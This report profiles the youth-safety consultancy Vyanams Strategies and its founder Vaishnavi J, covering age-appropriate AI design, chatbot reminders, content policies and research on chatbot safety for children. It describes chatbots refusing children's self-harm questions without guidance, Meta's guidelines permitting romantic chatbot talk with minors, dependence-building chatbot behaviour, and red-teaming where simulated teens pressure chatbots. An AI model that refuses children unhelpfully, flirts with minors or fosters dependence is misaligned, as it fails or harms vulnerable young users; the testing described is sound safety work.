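# Vaishnavi J and Vyanams Strategies: advising companies on products for children and teenagers

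## The firm, its founder and the services it offers

Vyanams Strategies (Vys, also written VYS) is an advisory firm that helps companies design digital products for children and teenagers and write rules to protect them. Vaishnavi J founded it around the start of 2024, after working on child safety at Google, Twitter and Meta. The firm's field extends beyond social media. In *Safety by Design with Vaishnavi J*, a Pondering AI podcast interview from the firm's first year, J included games, online shopping and AI chatbots among the places where children now socialize online. The companies behind many of these services did not plan for the large numbers of young people who use them.

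Vys works in trust and safety, technology companies' term for preventing and handling harm to users. Trust and safety staff write the rules on what people may post or what a chatbot may answer, and decide how to find and respond to violations. Large platforms have whole departments for this work, while a small company may have no one assigned to it.

Age-appropriate design means fitting a product's features, content and default settings to the age and development of its users. J told Pondering AI that a company with young users can either keep them out or build something suitable for them, and that companies tend to assume the first option. She said that a product manager once asked her how to keep children off a new product, and that after studying it she concluded children could use it with two or three small changes.

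Safety by design means considering safety and privacy at every stage of building a product. J starts at roadmapping, when a company decides what to build over the next quarter or year, whereas some companies treat safety by design as a check late in development. Her idea of safety is also broad, covering grooming, sexual exploitation, suicide, eating disorders and severe bullying, as well as anxiety, depression and whether young people find any support in the product.

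### J's career

J's first job after university was at Disney Imagineering, the studio that designs the company's theme parks. She told Navaroli (2025), in the podcast series *Through to Thriving*, that the studio had to keep children physically safe and still give them something magical, and that Disney prospered by doing both. She credits the job with forming her view of what companies can do. The host, Anika Collier Navaroli, disclosed at the start that she and J had been colleagues at Twitter, so the interview is sympathetic.

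By 2012 J was working on child safety at Google, where she became the child safety lead for a strategy team covering Asia-Pacific, the Middle East, Africa and Russia. In Ctrl-Alt-Speech's *Stuck in the Middleware with Youth*, a podcast episode from December 2025, she recalled wondering why a technology company was thinking about child safety. She then joined Twitter in Singapore and later moved to San Francisco. FOSI's *Vaishnavi J*, a biography from the Family Online Safety Institute, a non-profit, lists her as Twitter's first head of safety policy for Asia-Pacific and as the leader of its video content policies. She left Twitter to become head of safety and wellbeing at Instagram, and her role grew into head of youth policy across Meta's products, including Facebook, virtual reality and messaging. The dates of these jobs are less certain than their order, because Leimena's *Vaishnavi J*,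 a conference biography, gives overlapping years for Twitter and Meta, although J describes leaving one company for the other.

Twitter visibly influenced the advice she gives. Navaroli recalled that staff there could once only leave a post up or take it down, and said that tools for intermediate responses came later. J has made such responses a large part of her firm's work. In a *Trust and Safety Leader Interview* published in early 2024 by All Tech Is Human, a non-profit network for people in responsible technology, she called the choice between allowing and banning "a false binary". She said Vys helps companies find the points where they can reduce a harm, the measures they can take at each point, and a way to tell whether those measures work.

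J's former employers Google, Twitter and Meta were large enough to pay people to work out what a new regulation meant for a product. Most companies cannot afford to, and J told Pondering AI that this gap was one of her reasons for starting the firm.

### What the firm sells, and to whom

FOSI lists the firm's services as product guidance, content policies, operations workflows, trust and safety strategies and organisational design. Product guidance covers which features to build, change or withhold, and for which ages. A content policy is the written rules for what a product may show, say or allow. Operations workflows set out how to apply those rules, including when software acts alone and when a case goes to a human reviewer. Vys has written several content policies for chatbots and also does red teaming, which means deliberately trying to get a system to behave harmfully.

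One project shows why a company might pay for help with writing its rules. Vys worked with researchers to study how young people perceive violent threats online. J told Pondering AI that those who had spent years in games and voice chats were so used to such threats that neither sender nor recipient took them as threats. But the same young people could be badly hurt when someone posted a photo of four friends and tagged only three. Platforms punish the threat most severely and have no rule for the photo. J complained that adults had written the policies around what shocks adults. She did not propose going easier on threats, and she conceded that a rule against deliberate exclusion would be hard to write.

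Age assurance has become a larger part of the business. The term covers any method of establishing or estimating a user's age, from checking identity documents to inferring age from behaviour. In July 2025 Vys published a handbook for companies on implementing it. J had predicted that January that age verification was here to stay, whatever anyone thought of it in principle. She told Ctrl-Alt-Speech that she got considerable pushback from people who thought the question was still open.

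She advises combining several methods of checking age. She sees advantages in having app stores do it, an idea then before the US Congress. Users would go through the check once or a few times instead of in every app, and small developers would receive the same age signal as large ones. But a store's signal does not solve the problem of a tablet shared by a whole family, or cover children who use a web browser or a games console. A central database of ages would also attract hackers. And nobody has settled whether the store or the app is responsible when a wrong signal leads to a child being harmed.

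Much of the technology for this comes from outside vendors, which sell age checks, risk scores, moderation software and tests of AI systems. As of December 2025, Vys sold no software of its own. It helps clients choose a vendor and fit the vendor's product into their development process. J told Ctrl-Alt-Speech that this work is frustrating because the industry has many certificates and badges but no agreement on which count. When her team examined how different vendors arrived at their risk scores, it found no consistent method and had to rate the scores themselves. She worries that companies will buy the cheapest option.

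For companies without their own specialists, Vys offers what J calls "fractional" staff, part-time product managers and policy experts shared with other clients. They get the company ready to launch, then leave until it can afford a permanent team. Vys also serves better-resourced companies. All Tech Is Human's *Vaishnavi J*, a more recent biography, describes her as an adviser to executives and boards, and her firm as one that companies call when youth safety becomes "business-critical".

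The emphasis has shifted in less than three years. In early 2024 J expected brand safety (an advertiser's or platform's concern for its reputation) to bring in work, and she was pleased that more companies wanted to build responsibly from the start instead of patching products after launch. The newer biography leads with safety-by-design architecture, age assurance deployments and the risks AI poses to young people, and does not mention brand safety.

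Vys regularly says that it helps companies, civil society organisations and governments, but these groups are not equally important to its work. J told Ctrl-Alt-Speech that the firm's "end client" is a platform that has to put features or policies into practice. This fits the firm's list of services, since only a company with a product could use most of them.

The names of these platforms are not public. J named no client in her interviews with Navaroli, Ctrl-Alt-Speech, Pondering AI and All Tech Is Human, and neither FOSI nor All Tech Is Human names one in its biography of her. The firm's best-known publication, a framework for age-appropriate AI, grew out of work for a client. J thanked the client for letting her share a small part of that work but did not name them. Such confidentiality is normal in consulting, but it means that an outsider cannot ask a customer what Vys changed, or find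 out how much of its work is for governments.

Its collaborations are easier to trace. The 5Rights Foundation (2025), a charity that campaigns for children's rights online, lists J as a contributor to its code on children and AI, alongside academics, a barrister and specialists in technical standards. The listing is evidence of J's standing in the field, but not of a contract.

### The "translator"

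J usually calls the firm a "translator". Product managers have to consider research on how children use technology, regulators' requirements, and the expectations of parents and young people, usually with no training in child development or mental health. Vys joins the product and policy teams and works out with them what to build in response. J told Pondering AI that product managers often sound close to panic and ask her just to tell them what to build.

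J describes the firm's people as "product and policy specialists", not academics. They rely on universities and civil society groups for research on children and sometimes work with them as partners. The value of the firm's advice therefore depends on the quality of other people's research and on the firm's judgement in turning it into features. J's career is good evidence that she has had practice at turning research into features, but it cannot show that any particular recommendation works.

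Vys also translates for governments. J told Navaroli that there is an "asymmetry of expertise", because most people who understand how these products work are inside private companies, while the bodies meant to check those companies lack that knowledge. In her main example, officials associate private messages with danger and try to break the encryption. Someone who knows the systems would instead look at how an adult came into contact with a child in the first place and whether the platform had already flagged that adult's account, neither of which requires reading a message. She told Ctrl-Alt-Speech that Vys explains to governments what a proposal would mean for businesses in practice, and to companies how to meet the rule in a way that still suits the business. She calls this position the "messy middle" and believes it lets the firm be objective about the trade-offs.

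This calls for some caution because the companies in the middle also pay Vys. That conflict of interest matters most when the subject is who should carry responsibility. Interpretation is also a form of influence. Ben Whitelaw, the host of the Ctrl-Alt-Speech episode, discussed with J a paper by Lucas Wright, a doctoral student at Cornell University, on companies that sell trust and safety software. Wright observed that former platform employees founded many of these companies and that this background gives them unusual legitimacy. He also observed that their risk scores have become a common way of complying with the law, though no law requires them. Vys is a consultancy, not a software vendor, but Whitelaw saw a similarity to J's position, and J agreed with Wright's point about the scores.

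The firm is reluctant to take sides, most clearly on the Kids Online Safety and Privacy Act (KOSPA), a bill that the US Senate passed by 91 votes to 3 in 2024. Its most disputed part was a duty of care, a legal obligation on companies to take reasonable steps to prevent specified harms to young users. J told Pondering AI that Vys had no public view on the bill and did not lobby governments. She had written an article for Tech Policy Press, an online publication, on what the bill would mean in practice for a company, whether or not the reader agreed with it. She expected that companies would need expertise in subjects such as addiction and depression and would have to include safety in their roadmaps, and that those already following European rules would have less to change.

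This neutrality is limited. J argues openly against weakening encryption and against relying on warning labels for social media, and she treats the debate over whether to have age verification as finished. The firm's newsletter is not always neutral on the duty of care, either. *Congress Continues Debates Over the KIDS Act and KOSA*, an issue from July 2026, described that duty as a "key feature" missing from a later child safety bill. The firm published the issue, but a high-school intern drafted it and Vys consultants made only minor edits, so it is weak evidence of what the firm itself thinks.

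### Quire and public events

The newsletter, Quire, is free. In autumn 2026 Reletter's *Quire, by Vys*, a listing in a newsletter directory, showed 55 issues over about three years, or roughly three every two months. Quire is mainly a round-up of news on regulation, industry and research. Other issues carry excerpts from client work, because J wants people outside the client companies to have access to some of it. *What It Takes*, a series Vys develops with partners, covers the practical side of child safety measures, such as what is needed to develop a new age-assurance technology. Quire also runs occasional personal essays, including one on Renaissance Florence, children and AI.

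High-school interns draft some of the round-ups. Vys took on its first group of interns, along with graduate-school fellows, in the summer of 2025, and a new group in 2026. J told Navaroli that she values their ideas for reducing harm, and hiring them fits the firm's advice that clients involve young people in product development. Their role also makes the round-ups a poor source on points of law. One entry in the July 2026 issue opens with the statement that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, would not enforce the federal law on children's online privacy, but ends by limiting this to a single section of that law. Vys prefaced a later issue, on a court ruling about AI-generated abuse images, with a warning that it was not legal advice.

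The firm also runs workshops for parents on parental controls. In June 2026 it held its first workshop at New York Tech Week, on what it calls age-aware design. Around the same time it ran another with the Singapore Global Network, on the safety frameworks a company needs before releasing an AI application. Vys announced two sessions in July 2026 for TrustCon, the trust and safety profession's conference, one on designing AI for young people and the other on detecting child sexual abuse material without hash matching. Hash matching, the standard technique, compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known images, so it misses new material.

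## The public framework for age-appropriate AI

In May 2024 Vys published a method for working out what protections an AI product needs when children use it. The method, a shortened version of its client work, appeared in Quire's *Building a Framework for Designing Age-Appropriate AI*. At the time, researchers were arguing heatedly over whether smartphones and social media harm children. J hoped to avoid the same stalemate over generative AI, and thought extreme positions are harder to hold once people discuss how particular products and policies work.

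The method starts with a list of tasks that large AI models can perform for children. One chatbot may explain fractions, invent a story and give advice about a friend, and the risks differ by task. The developer then considers which children's rights need protection at each age and stage of development, and chooses measures under four headings: privacy and expression, fairness and equity, safety and wellbeing, and transparency and accountability.

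Vys names four of the documents it drew on. General Comment No. 25 is a UN committee's 2021 explanation of how the Convention on the Rights of the Child applies online. The UK Children's Code sets standards for how online services handle children's data. The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The fourth document is draft guidance on AI policy for children from UNICEF, the UN children's agency. Only the UK code and the EU act place duties on companies, since the UN comment interprets a treaty between states and UNICEF's guidance is advice. Working through Vys's four headings therefore does not guarantee that a company has complied with any of the laws behind them.

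The full version is much longer, with narrower age bands, particular aspects of AI models to consider, and an additional model of product development. Outside readers probably miss the narrower age bands most, because without them they have to decide for themselves when a protection that suits a young child becomes intrusive for a teenager.

J also pointed out that the four categories overlap. For example, transparency can help keep a product fair, and fairness helps protect a child's freedom of expression. She thought the individual measures were still worth considering, and expected the framework to change significantly.

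### An illustration: one chatbot, two ages

Suppose a 10-year-old and a 15-year-old use the same general chatbot for homework, and both start telling it about classmates who leave them out. The choices in this invented example are not Vys's.

Under privacy and expression, the developer might delete the younger child's chats after each session and let a parent turn the chatbot off. Google already lets parents of children under 13 turn its chatbot off, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's technology commission, JCOTS. The 15-year-old has a stronger claim to ask about health or sexuality without a parent reading the chat, so the developer might show parents how long the teenager spends on the chatbot but not the conversations. UNICEF's *Child Centric AI* recommends collecting little data from any child and not tracking children's emotions to make them use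 a product more.

For fairness and equity, the developer would test whether the chatbot gives some children worse help than others. The 10-year-old may get an answer meant for an adult, or the 15-year-old, if writing in a second language, may get a less detailed explanation than a classmate.

For safety and wellbeing, the chatbot could suggest early on that the 10-year-old talk to a parent or teacher. It could discuss with the 15-year-old what to say to the classmates, and refer the teenager to a crisis service at any sign of self-harm. The 5Rights Foundation's *Children & AI Design Code* (2025) warns that a 15-year-old may be at far greater risk than a five-year-old in many contexts, since teenagers use more products with less supervision.

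Transparency and accountability covers telling a 10-year-old and a 15-year-old, in words each understands, that they are talking to software. It also covers complaints. The 15-year-old might report a bad answer alone, but the 10-year-old would probably need a way to report it that involves an adult.

The four headings can conflict. If the chatbot alerted a parent at every mention of distress, it might protect the 10-year-old but teach the 15-year-old to stop mentioning distress. Working through the framework reveals this conflict, but the headings alone do not resolve it.

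### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

J's clearest example of a measure from the framework is to remind children repeatedly that the chatbot is not human. She told Pondering AI in late 2024 that this should be "a baseline", and that such reminders were rare in most chatbots. She argued that children and teenagers form attachments to many things, including technology. Research on voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa had already established this, so companies could build on it.

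J was answering a question about a teenager who had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot. She called the death awful and said safety by design offered several ways a company might prevent something like it. She described reminders first, though she did not say they would have saved him.

Her case for reminders assumes that children forget a chatbot is software and that remembering it would weaken their attachment. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, disputed both assumptions in an opinion paper in February 2026. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they cite several studies in which people in relationships with chatbots knew they were talking to software and became attached anyway. People may even confide in a chatbot because it is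 not human and will not tease them or turn the whole school against them, and confiding then deepens the attachment.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also fear that a reminder could make an isolated person feel lonelier or, in the worst case, encourage someone to think of leaving this reality to join the chatbot. Campos-Castillo said that a young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message. The two researchers want research on when a chatbot should send reminders and when it should not. Their argument rests on studies of attachment and confiding, not on a trial of reminders.

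*Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) gives their view some support. Participants tended to confide more deeply if they rated the AI as both clearly non-human and high in "structural similarity", which the study links to feeling understood. But the finding is exploratory, because confiding a great deal may have changed how people then rated the AI.

The best evidence for J's position comes from an experiment with children of roughly the right age. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 children aged 11 to 15, and their parents, two short written chats about a pupil whose group had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot said it cared and would always be there to listen. In the other, it was kind but spoke impersonally and mentioned that AI has no feelings. On five-point scales, the children rated the impersonal chatbot as less human-like (3.30 against 4.03) and felt less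 close to it (2.83 against 3.62). They also trusted it less.

Kim and colleagues concluded that the two styles seemed similarly helpful, since the difference was not statistically significant. That conclusion is shaky because average helpfulness fell from 4.29 to 3.88 with the impersonal style, a larger drop than the one in trust, which did reach significance. Setting aside those who wanted neither chatbot or were unsure, two-thirds of the children preferred the affectionate one and 14% preferred the impersonal one, compared with 29% of parents. Children who preferred the affectionate chatbot had, on average, poorer family relationships and more anxiety than those who chose the impersonal one, so the children J most wants to protect may be the ones who would most resent the change.

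The experiment is also an imperfect test of reminders. The children read someone else's chat once instead of having their own. The impersonal chatbot said it had no feelings, but its whole manner was different too, so it is unclear which made the difference.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, but users who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. This fits J's concern about children who mistake software for a friend, although it does not show that reminding them it is software would change how they see it.

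None of this research put repeated reminders into children's own conversations, so J's measure is untested in the form she proposed. There is somewhat better evidence for changing how the chatbot talks throughout a conversation. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, recommends warm replies that stay honest about the system not being human. It also advises developers to let conversations end naturally and to prevent the chatbot from acting jealous or needy when a user leaves.

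Lawmakers acted without waiting for better evidence. *CA SB243*, which the California Legislature passed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. From January 2027, Washington State will require operators to tell minors that a chatbot is not human at the start of a chat and at least hourly, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Washington HB 2225*. In *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) counted 12 states with laws on companion chatbots by September 2026 and found that the laws commonly require telling users they are talking to AI. The US House of Representatives has passed a bill that would also require chatbots to disclose that they are not human and to remind minors to take a break after three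 hours.

These intervals do not necessarily produce the frequent reminders J had in mind. California's three-hour rule applies to continuing interactions, so a child who chats for 40 minutes every evening might never see the notice, though they would still get the separate mandatory disclosure that the chatbot is AI. Attachment can grow over many such short conversations. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) similarly criticizes such laws for addressing acute harm within one interaction but missing slow changes in where people turn for support.

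JCOTS reviewed two Virginia bills that would have required pop-up notices every 30 minutes. It instead recommended a fixed notice that stays on screen for the whole conversation, with a separate message every two hours suggesting a break. A fixed notice would remind a child without interrupting a painful conversation, the situation that most worried Laestadius and Campos-Castillo, but users might stop reading it.

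### AI companions

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Vys recommends more than reminders for these products. In January 2025, Quire's *What will influence companies' child safety roadmaps in 2025?* (2025) advised companies to restrict companion features by age, so that younger users get features focused on education or entertainment. The issue acknowledged that companies might need to look further into age verification to do this.

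Restricting features makes more sense than restricting a category of apps. JCOTS cites a Pew survey of American teenagers in which 59% used ChatGPT and 9% used Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Teenagers can seek comfort from either, so the commission saw no useful policy distinction between companion chatbots and other chatbots that people use for companionship.

"Entertainment" is the weak part of the advice, because role-play with an invented character is entertainment but can also lead to attachment. JCOTS describes a study of 318 posts in a Reddit forum about Character.AI by people who said they were 13 to 17. Many began with creative play or a wish for support, and some went on to obsessive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from friends. The posts come from people troubled or interested enough to write, so they cannot show how common this is. But they suggest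 that a developer following Vys's advice would have to restrict particular behaviours, such as professing love or asking a child not to leave, whatever the product's purpose.

Restricting chatbots can also deprive teenagers of benefits. In a survey by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for families, nearly 40% of teenagers who used AI companions said they had applied social skills practised with the chatbot to real relationships. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper for a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that age verification and blanket bans are ineffective measures borrowed from social media policy, and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

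Companies and lawmakers have nevertheless moved towards restriction. Character.AI stopped offering minors open-ended chats in 2025. In October 2026 New York's governor signed a law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), it bars twelve categories of chatbot features for minors and for anyone whose age the company has not checked. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation. Popular AI's *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (2026) reports that the list includes simulated emotional relationships and flattery. The law in effect requires companies to follow Vys's 2025 advice on those features.

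### The 5Rights code

The 5Rights code, to which J contributed, came out in March 2025, ten months after Vys's framework. The code does not list individual contributions, so its similarities to Vys's framework are not evidence of J's influence. Both address concerns about attachment. The code lists "capture" as a common risk, which covers designs that hold a child's attention and the relationships children form with chatbots.

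The code applies to chatbots that children might use, to systems trained on children's data, and to systems that adults use to make decisions about children, such as when a school predicts pupils' potential. Developers must meet nine criteria, including safety, fairness, reliability and a way for children to seek redress. The process runs from preparation, through data and development, to the system's retirement.

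Much of the code concerns who makes decisions. A company has to appoint a senior accountable leader, assemble people with the necessary skills (including child development) and record its reasoning at each stage. Top executives must approve the record in writing. The measures required depend on the product rather than the company's size. A start-up with an image generator has to prevent abuse images as thoroughly as a large company would. A chatbot that handles parcel deliveries may need no extra measures, even if a large company runs it. A developer who cannot meet the code must either narrow the product so that it does not affect children or not build it.

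Vys asks for much less in its public framework. A developer can use the tasks, ages and headings to list possible measures in a planning meeting. That makes it easier for a small company to start, but J's public descriptions include no compulsory records, named decision-maker or standard for judging whether the work is adequate. The fuller client version may be stricter.

Anyone with a test account can check some results of either approach, such as whether a reminder appears or whether a child's account offers romantic role-play. The code gives an outside assessor more to examine because it requires a traceable record and asks companies to explain their protective measures and how well they work. But the code is voluntary, and a company can keep its internal files private. With access to them, an assessor could learn why the company chose to remind children every hour instead of every three,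 and whether it had tested either interval with children.

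## How the advice is meant to change a product

Vys wants to advise a company while it is still drawing up its roadmap, the plan of what to build next. J told Pondering AI that this is the time to consider what regulators, users, civil society groups and advertisers expect. When she gave the interview, in late 2024, she had just spent two months helping companies do this for their 2025 roadmaps.

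### Youth councils and circuit breakers

Some companies consult a youth council, a group of young people, about their products. J told Navaroli that the consultation usually comes too late. Product managers rank their features for the next six months and start designing, and someone suggests asking young people only when the managers are 50% or 60% of the way through. The company then collects the council's comments, thanks the members, hands out branded gifts and carries on.

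J advises companies to hold the council's sessions before roadmapping begins, so that young people can influence what goes on the roadmap. Vys has also recommended that clients build in "circuit breakers", dates fixed in advance, such as the second week of February, when a team takes its early ideas to the youth council before settling them. A fixed date is harder to skip when a deadline is close. J described a chance to test ideas and did not mention a veto, although the name suggests that work stops if the young people object.

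Between these sessions, product managers and engineers are responsible for checking their own designs. Vys has helped clients write a standard process for asking whether a product upholds young people's rights, including safety, privacy and access to information. These rights can conflict. For example, a filter that hides every mention of sex may keep a 13-year-old from seeing both pornography and advice on contraception. J wants teams to raise such conflicts with the youth council and trust and safety staff well before launch.

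J does not expect young people to design the solution, and her example is Instagram's Restrict tool. Teenagers wanted a better way to deal with bullying, and Instagram learned from them that they often wanted less of the other person in their lives without ending the relationship. A block button, the obvious response, would have cut that person off, so Instagram built Restrict, which only limits their contact. J told this story as Instagram's former head of safety and wellbeing, and she gave no figures on how many teenagers use the tool or whether it reduces bullying.

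A little evidence suggests that early consultation changes decisions. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Highlights from the 2026 Youth Design Team* describes a winter of workshops in which young people commented on early products and prototypes by nine adult fellows. At the final session, the fellows gave examples of decisions they had made differently as a direct result. One had reconsidered which age group his product suited. However, these were the fellows' own accounts, and they had joined a programme built around working with young people. A product team with a launch date may be less willing to change its plans, and a changed decision does not always make a product safer.

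### From a rule to a response

Once a company knows what it is building, it needs a content policy. J argues that the policy means little without enforcement guidelines, which are instructions for detecting breaches and deciding what happens next. Her example is a rule that a chatbot must not use sexual language towards a young child. She raised the questions that follow from this rule but did not give Vys's answers, so the details of detection and review below are an illustration.

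The developer first has to decide how software will detect a breach, which requires some sign that the user is a child and a definition of sexual language that covers innuendo but not a biology lesson. The developer also has to decide what to automate. A chatbot answers within seconds, so software would have to check the reply before the child sees it. Human reviewers could later read a sample of conversations, along with cases where the software's result was uncertain, and use what they found to correct the software.

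The next step is remediation, what the chatbot does when a rule applies. J listed four options: refusing to answer, deflecting, telling the child to talk to an adult, and offering guidance and education. If a nine-year-old asks what a sexual word means, all four might comply with the rule, but the child would have a very different experience with each.

In *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (2025), J argued that a flat, judgmental "no" can leave a teenager feeling shut down, while a gentle deflection can keep their trust and still move the conversation away from danger. A teenager who is flatly refused after admitting to loneliness may look for comfort somewhere riskier.

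Chatbots often refuse badly. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, tested 13 models on questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. In the self-harm category, 83.8% of replies were refusals without adequate guidance. Telling the models that they were answering a child of that age raised their average score by 1.67 points on a five-point scale, compared with giving no hint. Another AI model scored the replies more strictly than the other models considered for the job, so the improvement is more informative than the absolute scores.

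Referring a child to an adult can also be unsafe. Arif and colleagues examined 65 replies to questions in which a parent or relative might be the one causing harm. About a quarter recommended a parent or family member without checking that this person was safe, and fewer than a third clearly suggested someone outside the situation. A developer who chooses this response therefore has to specify which adult the product should recommend.

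Vys has published its own policy, including enforcement, in *Part 1*, an editorial written with the software company Zentropi. The editorial describes rules on suicide and self-harm for teenagers, which cover posts on a platform, not a chatbot's replies. A platform can remove a post, hide it from feeds and search results with or without adding a warning, or leave it alone.

There are two versions, one for ages 13 to 15 and one for ages 13 to 17. The first has the platform remove posts expressing active thoughts of suicide, while the second keeps them up behind a warning and doesn't recommend them. Vys was influenced by research on the "Papageno effect", which found that stories of hope and recovery can help protect people against suicide. Because the effect is unproven in younger adolescents, Vys preferred to remove too much for that group than too little. The first version also removes posts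 in which younger teenagers try to counsel a friend in crisis, on the grounds that they lack the skills to do so safely.

This is far more specific than the firm's public AI framework, and a company could use it. But all four actions apply only to the post and offer no help to the person who wrote it. If a 14-year-old wrote about wanting to die, the platform would remove the post, but it would need a separate rule to make sure someone responded to the child.

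Vys wrote the policy for software to apply. Zentropi's model, which *CoPE* (2025) describes, takes a written policy as input and labels content against it. Older systems learned from labelled examples, so changing a policy meant weeks or months of relabelling, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*. With a model like Zentropi's, a company can edit the document instead. People still have to check that the model applies the policy correctly, so Vys labelled more than 1,100 pieces of content by hand, deliberately including many of the worst cases, which are rare in ordinary use.

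OpenAI has taken a similar approach. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) lists six areas that the company's first set of policies for developers covered, including graphic sexual content and romantic role-play. The list has no separate area for suicide and self-harm, the subject of Vys's policy.

### The Meta chatbot guidelines

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with minors, according to Georgetown Law's *AI Companions & Harms to Children*. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages that allowed this after Reuters asked about them. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and 44 state attorneys general sent a warning letter to Meta and other technology companies. Besliu (2025) reported in *EU's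 Role in Teen AI Safety* that Meta later promised to train its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers and to direct them to professional help.

J discussed the document with Navaroli a few weeks after the Reuters report, and said she was speaking for herself as a former Meta employee. She found the document fascinating but "really incomplete", because readers could not tell how Meta detected breaches, when a person reviewed them or what the chatbot did instead of answering. She worried that such "gotcha moments" lead to calls to ban all AI companions before anyone has worked out what the problem is.

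She is right that a policy document cannot show how often chatbots flirted with children, but her objection is weaker here than it would be for most leaked policies. Enforcement guidelines cover what happens when a chatbot breaks a rule. This rule permitted the behaviour, so better detection of breaches would not have helped. Some other safeguard may have stopped these conversations in practice, but the document was still good evidence of what Meta had been willing to accept.

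### Red teaming with outside data

Companies can also red team a product to find out how it behaves. J told Navaroli that outsiders can do this too, without waiting for data that platforms often cannot legally share. Outsiders can survey young people about their experiences, and write and run their own test conversations.

J thinks this also helps testers look for the right harms. An adult writing test cases would probably include a violent threat in a game but forget a friend being left untagged in a photo, which may hurt more. She did not name the researchers behind that comparison or say how many young people took part, so her account doesn't show how common the reaction is.

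Vys's tests include conversations in which a child discloses self-harm, an adult grooms a child while appearing to build trust, or a child asks the chatbot to keep a secret from adults. In FOSI's *A Conversation with Vaishnavi J on Chatbots*, J said that ordinary childhood curiosity and boundary-testing could sometimes lead a chatbot to describe dangerous self-harm techniques or encourage sexual exploitation. She added that the same harmless question can get a safe answer once and an unsafe one the next time. To account for this, Common Sense Media often runs a prompt several times in its product tests.

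J gave no figures for these findings, such as failure rates, and named no models in her accounts to FOSI, Navaroli or Tech Policy Press. Her Tech Policy Press article mentions "interesting preliminary findings" on new ways to measure how chatbots affect teenagers, but does not report them. *Part 1* reports how many posts were labelled but not how accurately the software applied the policy to them. A second part covers putting the policy into operation.

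Independent research supports her view on timing. Data & Society's *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public red-teaming events. One of its main conclusions, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Red Teaming for Public Interest AI*, is that red teaming can be more effective while a system is still in development.

### What independent tests found

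There is now good evidence for J's point about boundary-testing. For *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots, using scenarios written by clinicians. They copied a conversation at a key moment and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager, such as accepting the chatbot's limit or using emotional pressure to keep asking. When the teenager pushed back, failure rates on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points.

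The study also tested an instruction that gave the teenager's age and asked the chatbot to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence. With it, the overall failure rate fell from 43.3% to 24.9%, and failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%. But chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time, and to self-harm about 75%. A written instruction seems to work much better for restraining how a chatbot talks than for getting it to notice danger. An AI model played the teenagers and another judged the replies, although clinicians checked samples of the conversations.

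J is also right to pay attention to requests for secrecy. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) includes 100 test conversations in which the danger is clear only from earlier messages. Even the best model often scored badly when the user used their relationship to pressure it, and the paper recommends separate tests for appeals to loyalty or confidentiality.

*YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined the filters companies use to catch harmful exchanges. Fifteen people aged 13 to 21 exported their chat histories from services such as ChatGPT and Character.AI and chose what to share. The researchers split the shared chats into 3,999 single exchanges and labelled 918 as unsafe. They added 8,450 exchanges written by AI to cover rarer dangers, bringing the YAIR dataset to 12,449.

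Most existing filters missed most of the risky snippets in the test set. OpenAI's moderation tool caught fewer than 5% of them, Meta's LLaMA Guard 3 about 8% and Google's Perspective 23%. Aegis, the best of the existing filters, caught 45%. With the researchers' own list of risks to young people, Aegis caught 66%, while LLaMA Guard 3 hardly improved. A better written policy therefore helps only if the software can apply it. The researchers also trained their own filter, YouthSafe, on YAIR. It caught 89%, though its training material was the same kind as the test material.

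These results fit J's complaint that adults base rules on what shocks adults. The existing filters did comparatively well on abusive language and much worse on manipulation and harm to social development. Even YouthSafe flagged a playful exchange with a murderer from a film as violent, but missed one in which a young person told a chatbot character about being bullied. But adults also decided what counted as risky in YAIR, so YAIR does not test J's claim about how young people rank harms.

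YAIR also offers some evidence that outsiders can build useful data. When Yu and colleagues trained YouthSafe without the AI-written snippets, the share of risky exchanges it caught fell from 89% to 67%. When they left out the real chats instead, the share fell by only one percentage point, although false alarms increased. But nearly three-quarters of the test snippets were also AI-written, which probably makes synthetic training data look more useful than it would be with real teenagers. The test also gave the filters only one exchange at a time, so it could not measure harm that builds up over weeks.

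In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) tested a finished product instead. They had an AI model write questions in the style of children, then repeatedly reworded them to find versions that drew inappropriate answers. Adults typed selected questions into ChatGPT through a child's account with parental controls on, and monitored the linked parent's inbox.

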